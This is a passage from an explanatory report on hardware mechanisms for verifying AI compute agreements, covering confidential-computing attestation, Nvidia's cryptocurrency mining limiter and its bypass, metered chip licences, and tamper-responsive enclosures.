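The second gap would remain even if the software never changed. A report describes only one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start another that uses a different model or has no monitor. The first machine cannot detect the other because confidential computing deliberately isolates them. An auditor might therefore see genuine reports from compliant jobs that appear to occupy the whole data centre while a small part of it runs something else.

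Gloria Z illustrates the scale of the problem with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. Hidden work that took up 1% of this capacity would have the equivalent of 100 GPUs:

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 FLOP per second.

A treaty proposed by researchers at MIRI has a strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The hidden work would reach it in

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

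Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation rough. The calculation assumes that the GPUs work at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 290 days, still less than a year.

In a year, the data centre could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, and 10^24 is roughly 0.3% of that. To rule out a run of this size, the verifier would need to account for about 99.7% of the capacity, including the time when chips were idle or under repair. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, it would need to account for 99.97%. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow ten times as much unexplained capacity.

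Nvidia's design makes it somewhat harder to hide work on a GPU that is already in use. A confidential virtual machine has exclusive use of its GPUs, so a second job must use other GPUs or wait until that machine releases them. Resetting a GPU for a new user destroys the keys that connected it to the old one, so a monitoring program would lose contact with it. In principle, a verifier could require operators to keep every registered GPU connected to approved software and to explain each interruption. But the owner can turn confidential mode off, and after a reset the GPU will run any job without it. Treaty plans therefore call for secure boot and record-keeping that an operator cannot secretly disable.

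Gloria Z suggests several checks on the total. The verifier could compare the declared jobs with the data centre's power use, or repeat randomly chosen jobs to see whether they needed the computation the operator reported. It could also challenge a GPU to do a quick calculation with the weights of the model it is supposedly running. A GPU holding a different model could not fetch the right weights in time. Each check makes it harder for an operator to lie consistently, but none has yet reached 99.7% accuracy, and Gloria Z lists complete accounting among the problems without a settled design.

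### The security record

Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, so the security records of all three companies matter.

For 2024, Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware roots of trust, the components on which all later security checks depend. A newer Intel comparison (2026) covers 2023 to 2025 but gives no total. By Intel's count, AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in confidential-computing firmware and seven times more in root-of-trust firmware. In processors released since 2023, outside researchers found ten vulnerabilities on AMD's platforms and one on Intel's.

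Intel is comparing itself with its main competitor, and the choice of categories affects the result. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* attributes some flaws that affect confidential computing to the surrounding hardware rather than to the confidential-computing firmware. A count limited to that firmware would omit these flaws, even though they could also leak a customer's secrets.

The available figure for Nvidia is less specific because it is not limited to confidential computing. TechRadar's *Intel slams Nvidia and AMD* gives Intel's count of 18 high-severity vulnerabilities in Nvidia's GPU products for 2024, including 13 that could let an attacker run code remotely. The count also depends on how hard people have looked, and Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia had no bug bounty programme (standing rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Gloria Z argues that many known vulnerabilities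 do not prove that an approach is broken, since complex systems always have bugs and researchers make slow progress on closed designs. By the same reasoning, finding few vulnerabilities in a closed design is weak evidence that it is secure.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in Nvidia's link between the CPU and the GPU. On one of the six routes they examined, the driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. An attacker who controls the host could follow the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. They could not assess the protection on the route that serves CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs, because the software is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed information.

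Researchers with physical access to servers have also obtained attestation keys. Nvidia says its design protects against basic physical attacks, such as recording the traffic between the processor and the GPU, but that "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. Gu and colleagues describe the same exclusion for the confidential virtual machines that Nvidia relies on.

The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears a curious administrator or a dishonest employee in a guarded building, but a verifier has to worry about the building's owner. With a stolen processor key, an operator could forge the report that covers the driver and the monitoring program, even if the GPU's own attestation remained genuine. Using these chips under a treaty would therefore require a way to stop the owner from tampering with them, such as a sealed enclosure.

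### Trust in the vendor's keys

Even if the chip were physically protected against its owner, the verifier would still depend on Nvidia. The company certifies the device keys, signs the firmware, publishes the expected measurements and decides which certificates remain valid. Using another company's verification service does not remove this dependence. Intel's Trust Authority checks the CPU but passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with Nvidia's reference values.

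Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of this technology to accept. Anyone who can certify new keys could produce valid reports with any measurements they liked, without a chip. This is a serious risk for a state if the vendor is based in a rival country. Nvidia could also make uncompromised chips fail verification by revoking their certificates.

Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer authority to approve firmware from the vendor to the verifier by revoking the vendor's signing key. The operator would then have to trust the verifier not to approve firmware that steals its models. Firmware could also require signatures from several parties, as in Simmons's seismic package, which had a signing unit from each state. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so no vendor has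 to create the key and put it into the chip. But someone trustworthy still has to record which public key belongs to which chip.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, so rival governments could examine the same circuits and start-up code before agreeing to rely on them. Some Chromebook laptops already contain open security hardware, which suggests that the approach is commercially practical. Gloria Z compares open designs with encryption methods and the Linux operating system, which competitors share partly because everyone can inspect them.

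Even with an open root of trust, the verifier would have to check finished chips against the published design, and the parties would have to agree on who certifies the keys. The root of trust would also be only a small part of a GPU, and the power sensor and the firmware that reads it might remain closed. O'Gara and colleagues favour opening the whole governance mechanism to inspection. They acknowledge that chip designers may fear for their trade secrets, and would publish only how the mechanism works, keeping the rest of the chip private.

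Gloria Z expects commercial demand to pay for part of this work. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use confidential computing to show customers that the companies cannot read their AI conversations, and such claims are more convincing if outsiders can inspect the hardware. But these companies mostly need protection from a dishonest cloud operator, and making the hardware withstand attacks by a state would bring them little extra business. Governments that want chips to meet the higher standard would probably have to pay for it or require it by law.

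## Chips that restrict their own use: the mining limiter and metered licences

An attestation report only informs the verifier, who must then decide what to do. A hardware-enabled mechanism can also enforce a rule directly, by slowing or stopping the chip. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with a built-in limit of this kind to make them less attractive to cryptocurrency miners, and within 15 months miners had regained full speed on most models. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a different limit for AI chips, which counts how much work a chip does without identifying what the work is for.

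### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In early 2021, Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, depended on mining, in which people earned currency by performing huge numbers of calculations called hashes. Graphics cards did this well, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to get one. NVIDIA's blog post of 18 February 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm, in effect classifying the card's workload, and cut its hash rate by about half.

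The cards' owners controlled the computers the cards ran in and stood to gain by removing the limit. Nvidia at first promised that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that the company then narrowed this promise to end users, who it said could not remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the card.

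Nvidia published little about how the handshake worked. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that it relied on checking the signatures on the driver and the BIOS. If an owner edited the driver to remove the limiter, Nvidia's signature would no longer match and the card would reject the driver.

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia released a driver that switched the limiter off in some configurations. The company had intended the driver, version 470.05, for developers and early testers of Windows, and said that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the file, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected Windows miners to be able to use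 it indefinitely. The release did less damage than it might have because industrial miners preferred Linux and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

Nvidia's repair applied only to new cards. Those shipped from mid-May 2021 needed driver version 466.27 or newer (466.27 came out after 470.05, despite its lower number). Smith suggests in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that Nvidia had probably blown a fuse in each new chip to block older versions of the BIOS, and that the newer BIOS required the newer driver. Later that month, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards that customers already owned would keep their full speed.

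Outside developers then recovered the lost speed in stages. NiceHash, a supplier of mining software, reached 70% of full speed in August 2021 and 100% in May 2022 on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million hashes a second, up from 85 to 88 million, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that the two remaining models reached 90% soon afterwards.

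Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, which left the limiter with no purpose. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal with a test on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. The new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million hashes a second to 103 million.

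Even if nobody had bypassed the limiter, miners would still have had a reason to buy the cards. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day in profit, so at its list price of $329 it would pay for itself in about 66 days. At half the profit, it would have taken about 132 days.

### Control over signed updates

Nvidia's mining limiter failed in March 2021 because Nvidia had signed an update that lacked the full limit. The limiter arguably still met the condition for a secure classifier, since no owner had to alter anything. The condition therefore has to cover everyone who can approve a new version, including a vendor that acts in good faith.

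The driver of October 2022 shows that a vendor can also remove a limit deliberately and without announcing it. The removal did no harm because Ethereum mining had already ended. Under a treaty, a chipmaker could likewise release firmware without a training detector, perhaps on its government's orders. The chips would truthfully attest that they were running the vendor's approved version, so a verifier that relied on the vendor's list of approved versions would not detect the removal.

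A thief with the vendor's signing keys could approve software too. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that in early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and leaked part of it, including two of the company's code-signing certificates. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) relays a report that criminals used the certificates to make Windows load malicious drivers. The reported misuse affected Windows computers rather than the firmware on Nvidia's cards, but the theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing keys.

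O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to a governance mechanism unless several international parties had agreed to it. Requiring a second signature would guard against a stolen key and against a vendor acting alone. It would have stopped Nvidia's faulty driver only if the second signer had tested the driver before signing. Petrie recommends that outside auditors and researchers do such tests, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers.

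Rollback protection is meant to stop a chip from running firmware versions found to be faulty after release. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, which an update can raise but nothing can lower. But a chip that never receives the update will go on accepting the faulty version. An owner who benefits from the fault has a reason to refuse the update, and Nvidia had no way to make people who had already bought their cards install one. If a chip needed a new licence every few weeks, the regulator could require, before issuing each one, an attestation that the owner has installed the update and raised the minimum version.

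### A licence for a set amount of work

Offline licensing came from earlier work by CNAS and by Kulp and colleagues. Petrie developed it into a detailed design for enforcing American export controls, in which an AI chip works only while it has an allowance from a signed licence. This licence is a small file that the chip reads, separate from the legal permission to export a chip. "Offline" means the chip needs no connection to the regulator. Its owner could email a list of device numbers and load the licence files sent in return. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips.

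The table adapts Petrie's licence to an allowance in FLOP.

| Field | Example | Check before the chip starts work |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | GPU 48213 | It matches the chip's own number |
| Licence ID | 17 | It is higher than that of any licence this chip has used |
| Allowance | 10^21 FLOP | The amount is reasonable, for instance not negative |
| Signature | A short string calculated from the other fields | It is valid under the regulator's public key |

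After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence and runs these four checks. If all four pass, the firmware records the licence ID as used, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down as the chip operates. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and the firmware looks for another licence.

Each of the four fields prevents a particular fraud. Without a device ID that the owner cannot change, one licence could unlock thousands of chips. The rising licence ID stops a chip from using the same licence twice. The signature prevents owners from writing their own licences, and it also covers the allowance, so they cannot increase the allowance on a genuine one.

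A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use up the licence in the table in

10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Petrie's example counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, and allows 10^15 of them. At a billion cycles per second, that is also 11.6 days. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow how long the chip has been in use. They suit a regulator who wants only to switch chips on or off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would instead count FLOP, the unit that rules on training runs already use. A chip working at 40% of full speed would take 29 days to use up 10^21 FLOP, but its clock would still run through 10^15 cycles in 11.6 days. Both units are workable because the hardware can measure them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes compute budgets for AI agents, rules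 out budgets in "abstract compute" because hardware can't measure it.

A licence limits one chip, but most proposed rules limit a whole training run. If 10,000 chips each receive a licence for 10^21 FLOP, they can together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 11.6 days without renewing any licence. With 1,000 chips, the same run would need ten rounds of licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents licensing as a way to ensure that runs above a certain scale need renewed approval. Licensing does this only if the allowance per chip multiplied by the number of chips stays below that scale. The regulator therefore has to know how many chips an owner can connect, or the chips need a further mechanism that limits how many can work together.

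The size of the allowance also determines how quickly a regulator can stop the chips. If the regulator refuses all further licences, the chips keep running until their allowances run out, and in this example 10,000 chips have time to finish the run. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but the regulator would have to issue more of them. For the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, it would issue about 20 licences every second if each lasted 11.6 days, and about 230 if each lasted a day. Computers can sign files at that rate, but officials would have to review whole organisations instead of individual chips.

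### A meter, a memory and a clock that the owner cannot turn back

Existing chips count much of what a licence might limit. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and data transfers. But these are ordinary performance counters, which users can reset. If an operator reset the FLOP count every day, it would never reach 10^21, and one licence would last for the life of the chip. A secure meter would reset only when permitted, such as when a new licence arrives. Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering and considers adapted performance counters the weakest against a determined opponent. They are also the cheapest, and may be good enough for domestic regulation of cloud companies that cooperate.

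The owner might also tamper with the wires that carry signals to the meter. Petrie suggests comparing several readings, for example from different clocks on the same chip. A mismatch must have a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the licence, or the owner could ignore it.

In Petrie's design, switching the chip off forfeits whatever remains of the current licence. An honest owner may lose several days' allowance, but a dishonest one gains no extra computation. The chip must, however, keep its list of used licences through a power cut, or the owner could load the same licence after every restart. The firmware must also record a licence as used before it adds the allowance. Otherwise the owner could start work, cut the power before the chip made the record, and load the licence again. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to expect power cuts timed in this way.

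Ordinary flash memory does not protect the record well enough. An owner could copy its contents, use a licence, and then write the old contents back. Signing the record would not help, because the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie's safer option is a counter made of on-chip fuses, which the firmware can blow but nobody can restore. The simplest version blows one fuse for each licence.

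Petrie expects a chip to have only tens or perhaps hundreds of spare fuse bits. With 100 of them and licences of 11.6 days, a chip could run for about 1,160 days, slightly more than the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI chips. Daily licences would use up the fuses in 100 days. Each restart also uses up a fuse because the chip loses its current licence, so a chip restarted weekly would run out in less than two years. A regulator who wants short licences would therefore need new chips with more protected memory, or a different way to stop reuse.

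With a nonce, the chip does not need to remember old licences. It generates a random value each time it starts, the owner sends that value to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only with it. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works this way, with an allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The drawback is that every restart requires an exchange with the regulator.

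An owner could stockpile a year's licences and go on working long after the regulator stopped issuing them. A secure clock on the chip would limit this by allowing each licence to have an expiry date. The clock would have to keep running while the chip was off and resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using sensors to correct for such changes, and erasing the chip's keys if a sensor gives an abnormal reading. Without a clock, the regulator could refuse to issue more licences until it received an attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones. That would keep the stockpile small but could not make an unused licence expire.

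### What happens when the allowance runs out

The throttle is the part of the chip that carries out the restriction. Petrie would stop the chip entirely, while O'Gara and colleagues also consider reducing its speed or restricting one function, such as memory transfers. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated partial throttles on a model of Nvidia's A100. Cutting one resource, such as the capacity of a shared on-chip memory, to an eighth slowed some inference calculations by up to 80%, and the throttles needed very little extra circuitry. The researchers aimed to restrain a dangerous AI model rather than a chip's owner, and they did not test training.

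A slowdown is a weak penalty for an owner who can buy more hardware. A chip that loses 80% of its speed still performs 2 × 10^14 operations per second and finishes 10^21 FLOP in 58 days. Five such chips do the work of one unrestricted chip, just as two of Nvidia's limited cards could mine as fast as one unlimited card. Buying more chips does not help if the restriction stops them completely, but then a late licence or a faulty meter also stops legitimate work.

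Attackers may disable the throttle instead of tampering with the meter, or use the chip in a way that avoids the allowance check. In a firmware design, one successful attack on that check defeats the whole limit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would instead place thousands of separate security blocks in the chip. Each would have its own allowance and control a small essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The main design stores only the public key for checking licences, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Ansari sees the redundancy as the design's strength and its physical exposure as the weakness, since the blocks are spread across the chip with no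 single protective boundary around them.

### Two signing keys

*Resourced Authority* calls the licence-signing key "the locus of governance authority". Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. If somebody destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key is useless by itself. A two-thirds rule would also let any bloc of more than a third of the regulators withhold licences from everyone.

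In the firmware design, the chipmaker can override the regulator, because the chip identifies the regulator by a public key in its firmware and the chipmaker signs that firmware. The chipmaker could replace the regulator's key with its own, or release a version with no meter, much as Nvidia did with its driver in 2021. Petrie recognises that a thief with the chipmaker's signing key, or an employee with access to it, could do the same. The later design builds the regulator's public key into the circuits, so whoever signs the firmware cannot change it. But if a thief obtains the matching private key, nobody can replace the public key on existing chips. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

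### Counting work or classifying it

Petrie expected the licensing firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because it does not need to distinguish between kinds of work. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Two years later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as lacking working prototypes, so nobody has shown publicly that the firmware is as easy to build as Petrie hoped.

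Nvidia had a fairly easy classification problem. Ethereum's algorithm was public, and miners could not change it much, because only correct results earned money. Even so, the limiter also slowed Ethereum Classic, while some other currencies could still be mined at full speed. AI training has no fixed algorithm, and an evader can disguise it in many ways, as tests of the 2026 training detector showed.

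A meter avoids this contest, but its count does not show what the work was for. The regulator has to judge the purpose from the owner's application, which may be false, and an owner licensed for inference can train instead. A rule that permits inference but forbids training still needs a classifier, perhaps connected to the meter so that only training reduces the allowance.

Errors would then have immediate effects. If chips slowed down whenever the 2026 detector flagged half a minute of work as training, about 300 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre serving customers would be wrongly slowed at any moment. A verifier who only receives reports can wait for a pattern before acting. An automatic throttle could also wait, but an evader could keep each burst of training shorter than the wait.

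### Reporting and enforcement

A system based on reports cannot cover chips that the verifier does not know about or cannot find. With licensing, a chip that loses contact with the regulator stops once it has used up its allowance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Licensing could therefore limit hidden clusters if their chips have the mechanism. A smuggler would have to keep obtaining licences under false pretences, and a regulator who found chips missing during an inspection could refuse to renew those chips' licences.

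Licensing also requires less disclosure. The regulator needs device numbers and evidence of which licences the chip has used, but not second-by-second readings of power and memory. O'Gara and colleagues count this as an advantage of enforcing rules on the chip. But owners then depend on whoever signs the licences. A network failure could stop their work unless each licence lasts long enough for them to get the next one by another route, and foreign governments object to a mechanism that would let another country disable their chips.

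Nvidia applied its mining limiter only to newly made cards, so the limiter did not affect older ones. Metered licences would also not restrict AI chips already in service unless the mechanism could be added to them. Petrie hopes to do this through a firmware update, because Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. The documentation does not show how much protected memory is free for recording licences. Governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips.

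The update would add no physical protection. Petrie accepts that someone with expensive equipment might defeat the firmware on individual chips, but relies on this being hard to do consistently on thousands of them. That leaves little margin of safety for large training runs, because about 3,900 chips performing 10^15 operations per second can complete 10^25 FLOP in a month, and fewer would be needed if the chips were faster.

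## Sealed enclosures around AI chips

Metered licences that run in firmware do not stop an owner from opening the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. "Flexible" means the parties to an agreement could change the rules on chips already in service, so they would not have to foresee every risk before manufacture. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the work. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the engineering.

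The design has three components. The guarantee processor checks what the AI chip does and signs statements about it. The secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. The interlock sits on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, so the guarantee processor can read or stop the traffic. An owner could use the system just to prove a claim, such as that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A group of states could also use it to block work that breaks agreed rules.

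### A second processor beside the AI chip

Baker and colleagues distrusted on-chip reporting partly because the same chip has to run the AI workload at full speed. A separate guarantee processor can be slow and simple, and its makers can publish the design without revealing anything about the GPU. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and acting on the majority result, although every extra manufacturer is another party that might sabotage the chip.

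The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the GPU because it checks only a sample of the work. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, so a processor with 1/192 of the GPU's power could recompute everything one unit does. If it recomputed randomly chosen results, software that regularly misdescribed its calculations would soon produce a mismatch.

An interlock closer to the centre of the chip can monitor more data but has to work faster. In an H100, about 3,000 gigabytes a second pass between the chip and its memory. NVLink, which connects neighbouring GPUs, can carry another 900, and the link to the wider network can carry 128. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively.

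They favour building the interlock into the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Companies other than the chip's designer can make this card, and Amazon already substitutes its own. But GPUs in the same rack can exchange data over NVLink without using the card. To monitor that work, the card would have to read the chip's memory through other components, and a sophisticated operator might falsify the data the card reads.

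The interlock also reveals which chips are working together, because their guarantee processors must exchange encryption keys before the chips can communicate. The processors could use this information to limit the size of a cluster. To save effort, each chip uses one key for everything it sends. An operator who broke into a single enclosure could therefore read or forge the traffic of every chip that had shared its key with that enclosure.

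### Counting FLOP across many chips

A meter on each chip cannot show whether a thousand chips are training one model or a thousand. Petrie and Aarne's main worked example deals with this by attaching a record of past computation to the data that chips exchange:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
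3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its full list of sessions and counts.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own list. For a session that is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, counting its own work twice. If each chip instead lists every contributing chip's operations separately, B's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000.

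For a million chips, the list is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange. A chip may keep calculating while it sends data, which would make the list out of date before the transfer ended. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this extra work and halts the transfer if the chip exceeds it.

Restarting a chip resets its count but also erases the model, so the operator has to load the model again from outside. The operator could cheat by disguising a half-trained model as training data. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock record a hash of the data that enters. An auditor would then confirm either that they had inspected the data with that hash or that a set time had passed since they first saw the hash. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, an operator could still reach 10^27 FLOP in ten successive runs. Petrie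 and Aarne estimate that this would take at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, so it would take 27 months plus the training time.

The scheme assumes that each chip's count is right. That count might come from performance counters, the code the chip executes or its power use, and the enclosure has to protect whichever source the designers choose. The total is an upper bound, since it includes all the work that *could* have influenced a result. If an operator mixes unrelated jobs on the same chips, the total may include all of them.

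### Changing the rules

Like the licensing proposals, flexHEG would divide control of updates among several signatories. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it, counting each party only once. Adjusting a threshold within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger one.

If five of seven states must sign an update, any three can block a security fix. An update can also change the number of signatures required or the list of signatories, so five states could use a single update to exclude the other two from all later decisions unless the rules forbade it.

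An owner who refuses to update a device that only reports does little harm, because the device's signed statements show which version of the rules it applies. A device that enforces rules would stop working without regular updates, much as a metered chip stops without a new licence. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the time between updates, which would give an owner who found a flaw up to three months to exploit it.

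Some states will worry that others could use updates to shut down their chips. The designers could guarantee a slower mode of operation that no update can remove, but then nobody could repair a flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation.

### Detecting an intruder

An enclosure can detect a break-in using a fine conductor embedded in its walls and folded back and forth to form a mesh. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the measurement and sets off the alarm. Manufacturers have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that store keys and calculate signatures.

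Continuous measurement needs continuous power. An alternative is to make the enclosure itself a physically unclonable function (PUF), like the circuits that Gloria Z suggested for device keys. When the device starts, a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly between enclosures, and calculates a secret key from them, so the key need not be stored while the power is off. If someone has damaged the mesh while the power was off, the changed measurements produce the wrong key, and the device cannot decrypt the secrets it needs for signing. O'Gara and colleagues warn against confusing such an enclosure with the PUFs inside some memory chips, which do not protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

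Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to interrupt an attack on a running device, so O'Gara and colleagues would have the circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has the key. While the device is running, the key also passes through wires and registers that an attacker might probe. The designers would have to place these where nobody could reach them without first damaging the mesh. Losing the key disables a chip only if the chip needs something that the key encrypts. If that is its firmware, Petrie and Aarne point out, one employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that would revive every chip.

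Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure as well as its walls. A transmitter sends radio waves through the interior, and a receiver records how they reflect and spread. Opening the enclosure or inserting a tool should change the recorded pattern. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only against metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect other materials.

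Additional sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne propose distributing the sensors and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not prevent a response by disabling a central alarm. O'Gara and colleagues also propose having the different detection methods check one another, which makes them harder to study and defeat one at a time.

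### What the device does after an alarm

The device can erase its key so that an attacker who gets inside cannot use it to sign false reports. The verifier still has to learn about the intrusion. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every device send a frequent "all OK" message, and that somebody investigate any device that stops sending it.

A chip can still calculate without its key, so an enclosure that is supposed to enforce rules on future use has to disable the chip before the intruder reaches the controls. It could delete calibration values that the chip needs, apply a damaging voltage or permanently alter thousands of tiny switches. The voltage method could be added to existing boards, but the switches have to be part of the chip's design. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas conference, reported physical destruction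 tests on Nvidia's P100 that pulverised the chip in some set-ups and left it intact in others.

Anyone who could trigger the tamper response remotely could destroy a rival's data centre. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the response separate from the guarantee processor, with no connection that could carry a command to it.

An enclosure with active sensors needs power from the moment the factory seals it. Otherwise an attacker could intercept a shipment and open the enclosures while the sensors were off. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside each enclosure or a power supply during transport. A device could treat a nearly empty battery as an attack and erase its keys, but then a chip that spent too long in a warehouse would arrive unusable. They also suggest a large battery outside the enclosure and a small one inside. If someone removed the large one, the small one would trigger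 the tamper response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. An enclosure based on a physical unclonable function (PUF) does not need a battery to protect its secrets while it is off.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An enclosure around a B200 has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the barrier also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid must cross it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio to detect whether anyone has disturbed the foam. Liquid could circulate in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Reuel and colleagues see the same difficulty with the fast data links between chips, which also have to cross the barrier.

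Repairs are also a problem, because hardware in large clusters fails often and a technician cannot replace a part inside an enclosure that must stay shut. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. The enclosure could contain spare chips to keep the system working after a few failures. This suits racks in which every GPU connects to central switches. It is harder with Google's chips, which pass data along a grid, because a failed chip leaves a gap in the grid.

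No published figure gives the false-alarm rate of an enclosure on an AI chip, but a simple assumption shows how reliable it would have to be. Suppose each chip has its own enclosure, which gives a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 chips,

100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day.

At the same rate, Meta's 16,000 chips would have had about 24 false alarms in 54 days, increasing interruptions by roughly 5%. An operator could tolerate this rate if an alarm only pauses the chip or erases a key that an inspector can replace.

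If every false alarm destroys a chip, the larger cluster loses 1% of its chips each year, worth $30 million at $30,000 apiece. Over a three-year working life, it loses about 3%. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would typically accept extra costs of 1–2%, or 5% if a regulation required it. Destroying chips in response to alarms would therefore require either a false-alarm rate below one per century or strong government backing.

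False alarms can also hide real tampering. An operator who opened ten enclosures could report the resulting alarms as ten more faulty sensors among the thousand. To detect this, the verifier would have to examine every device that had raised an alarm. At Shavit's assumed rate of a thousand chips a year, that would occupy one inspector full-time.

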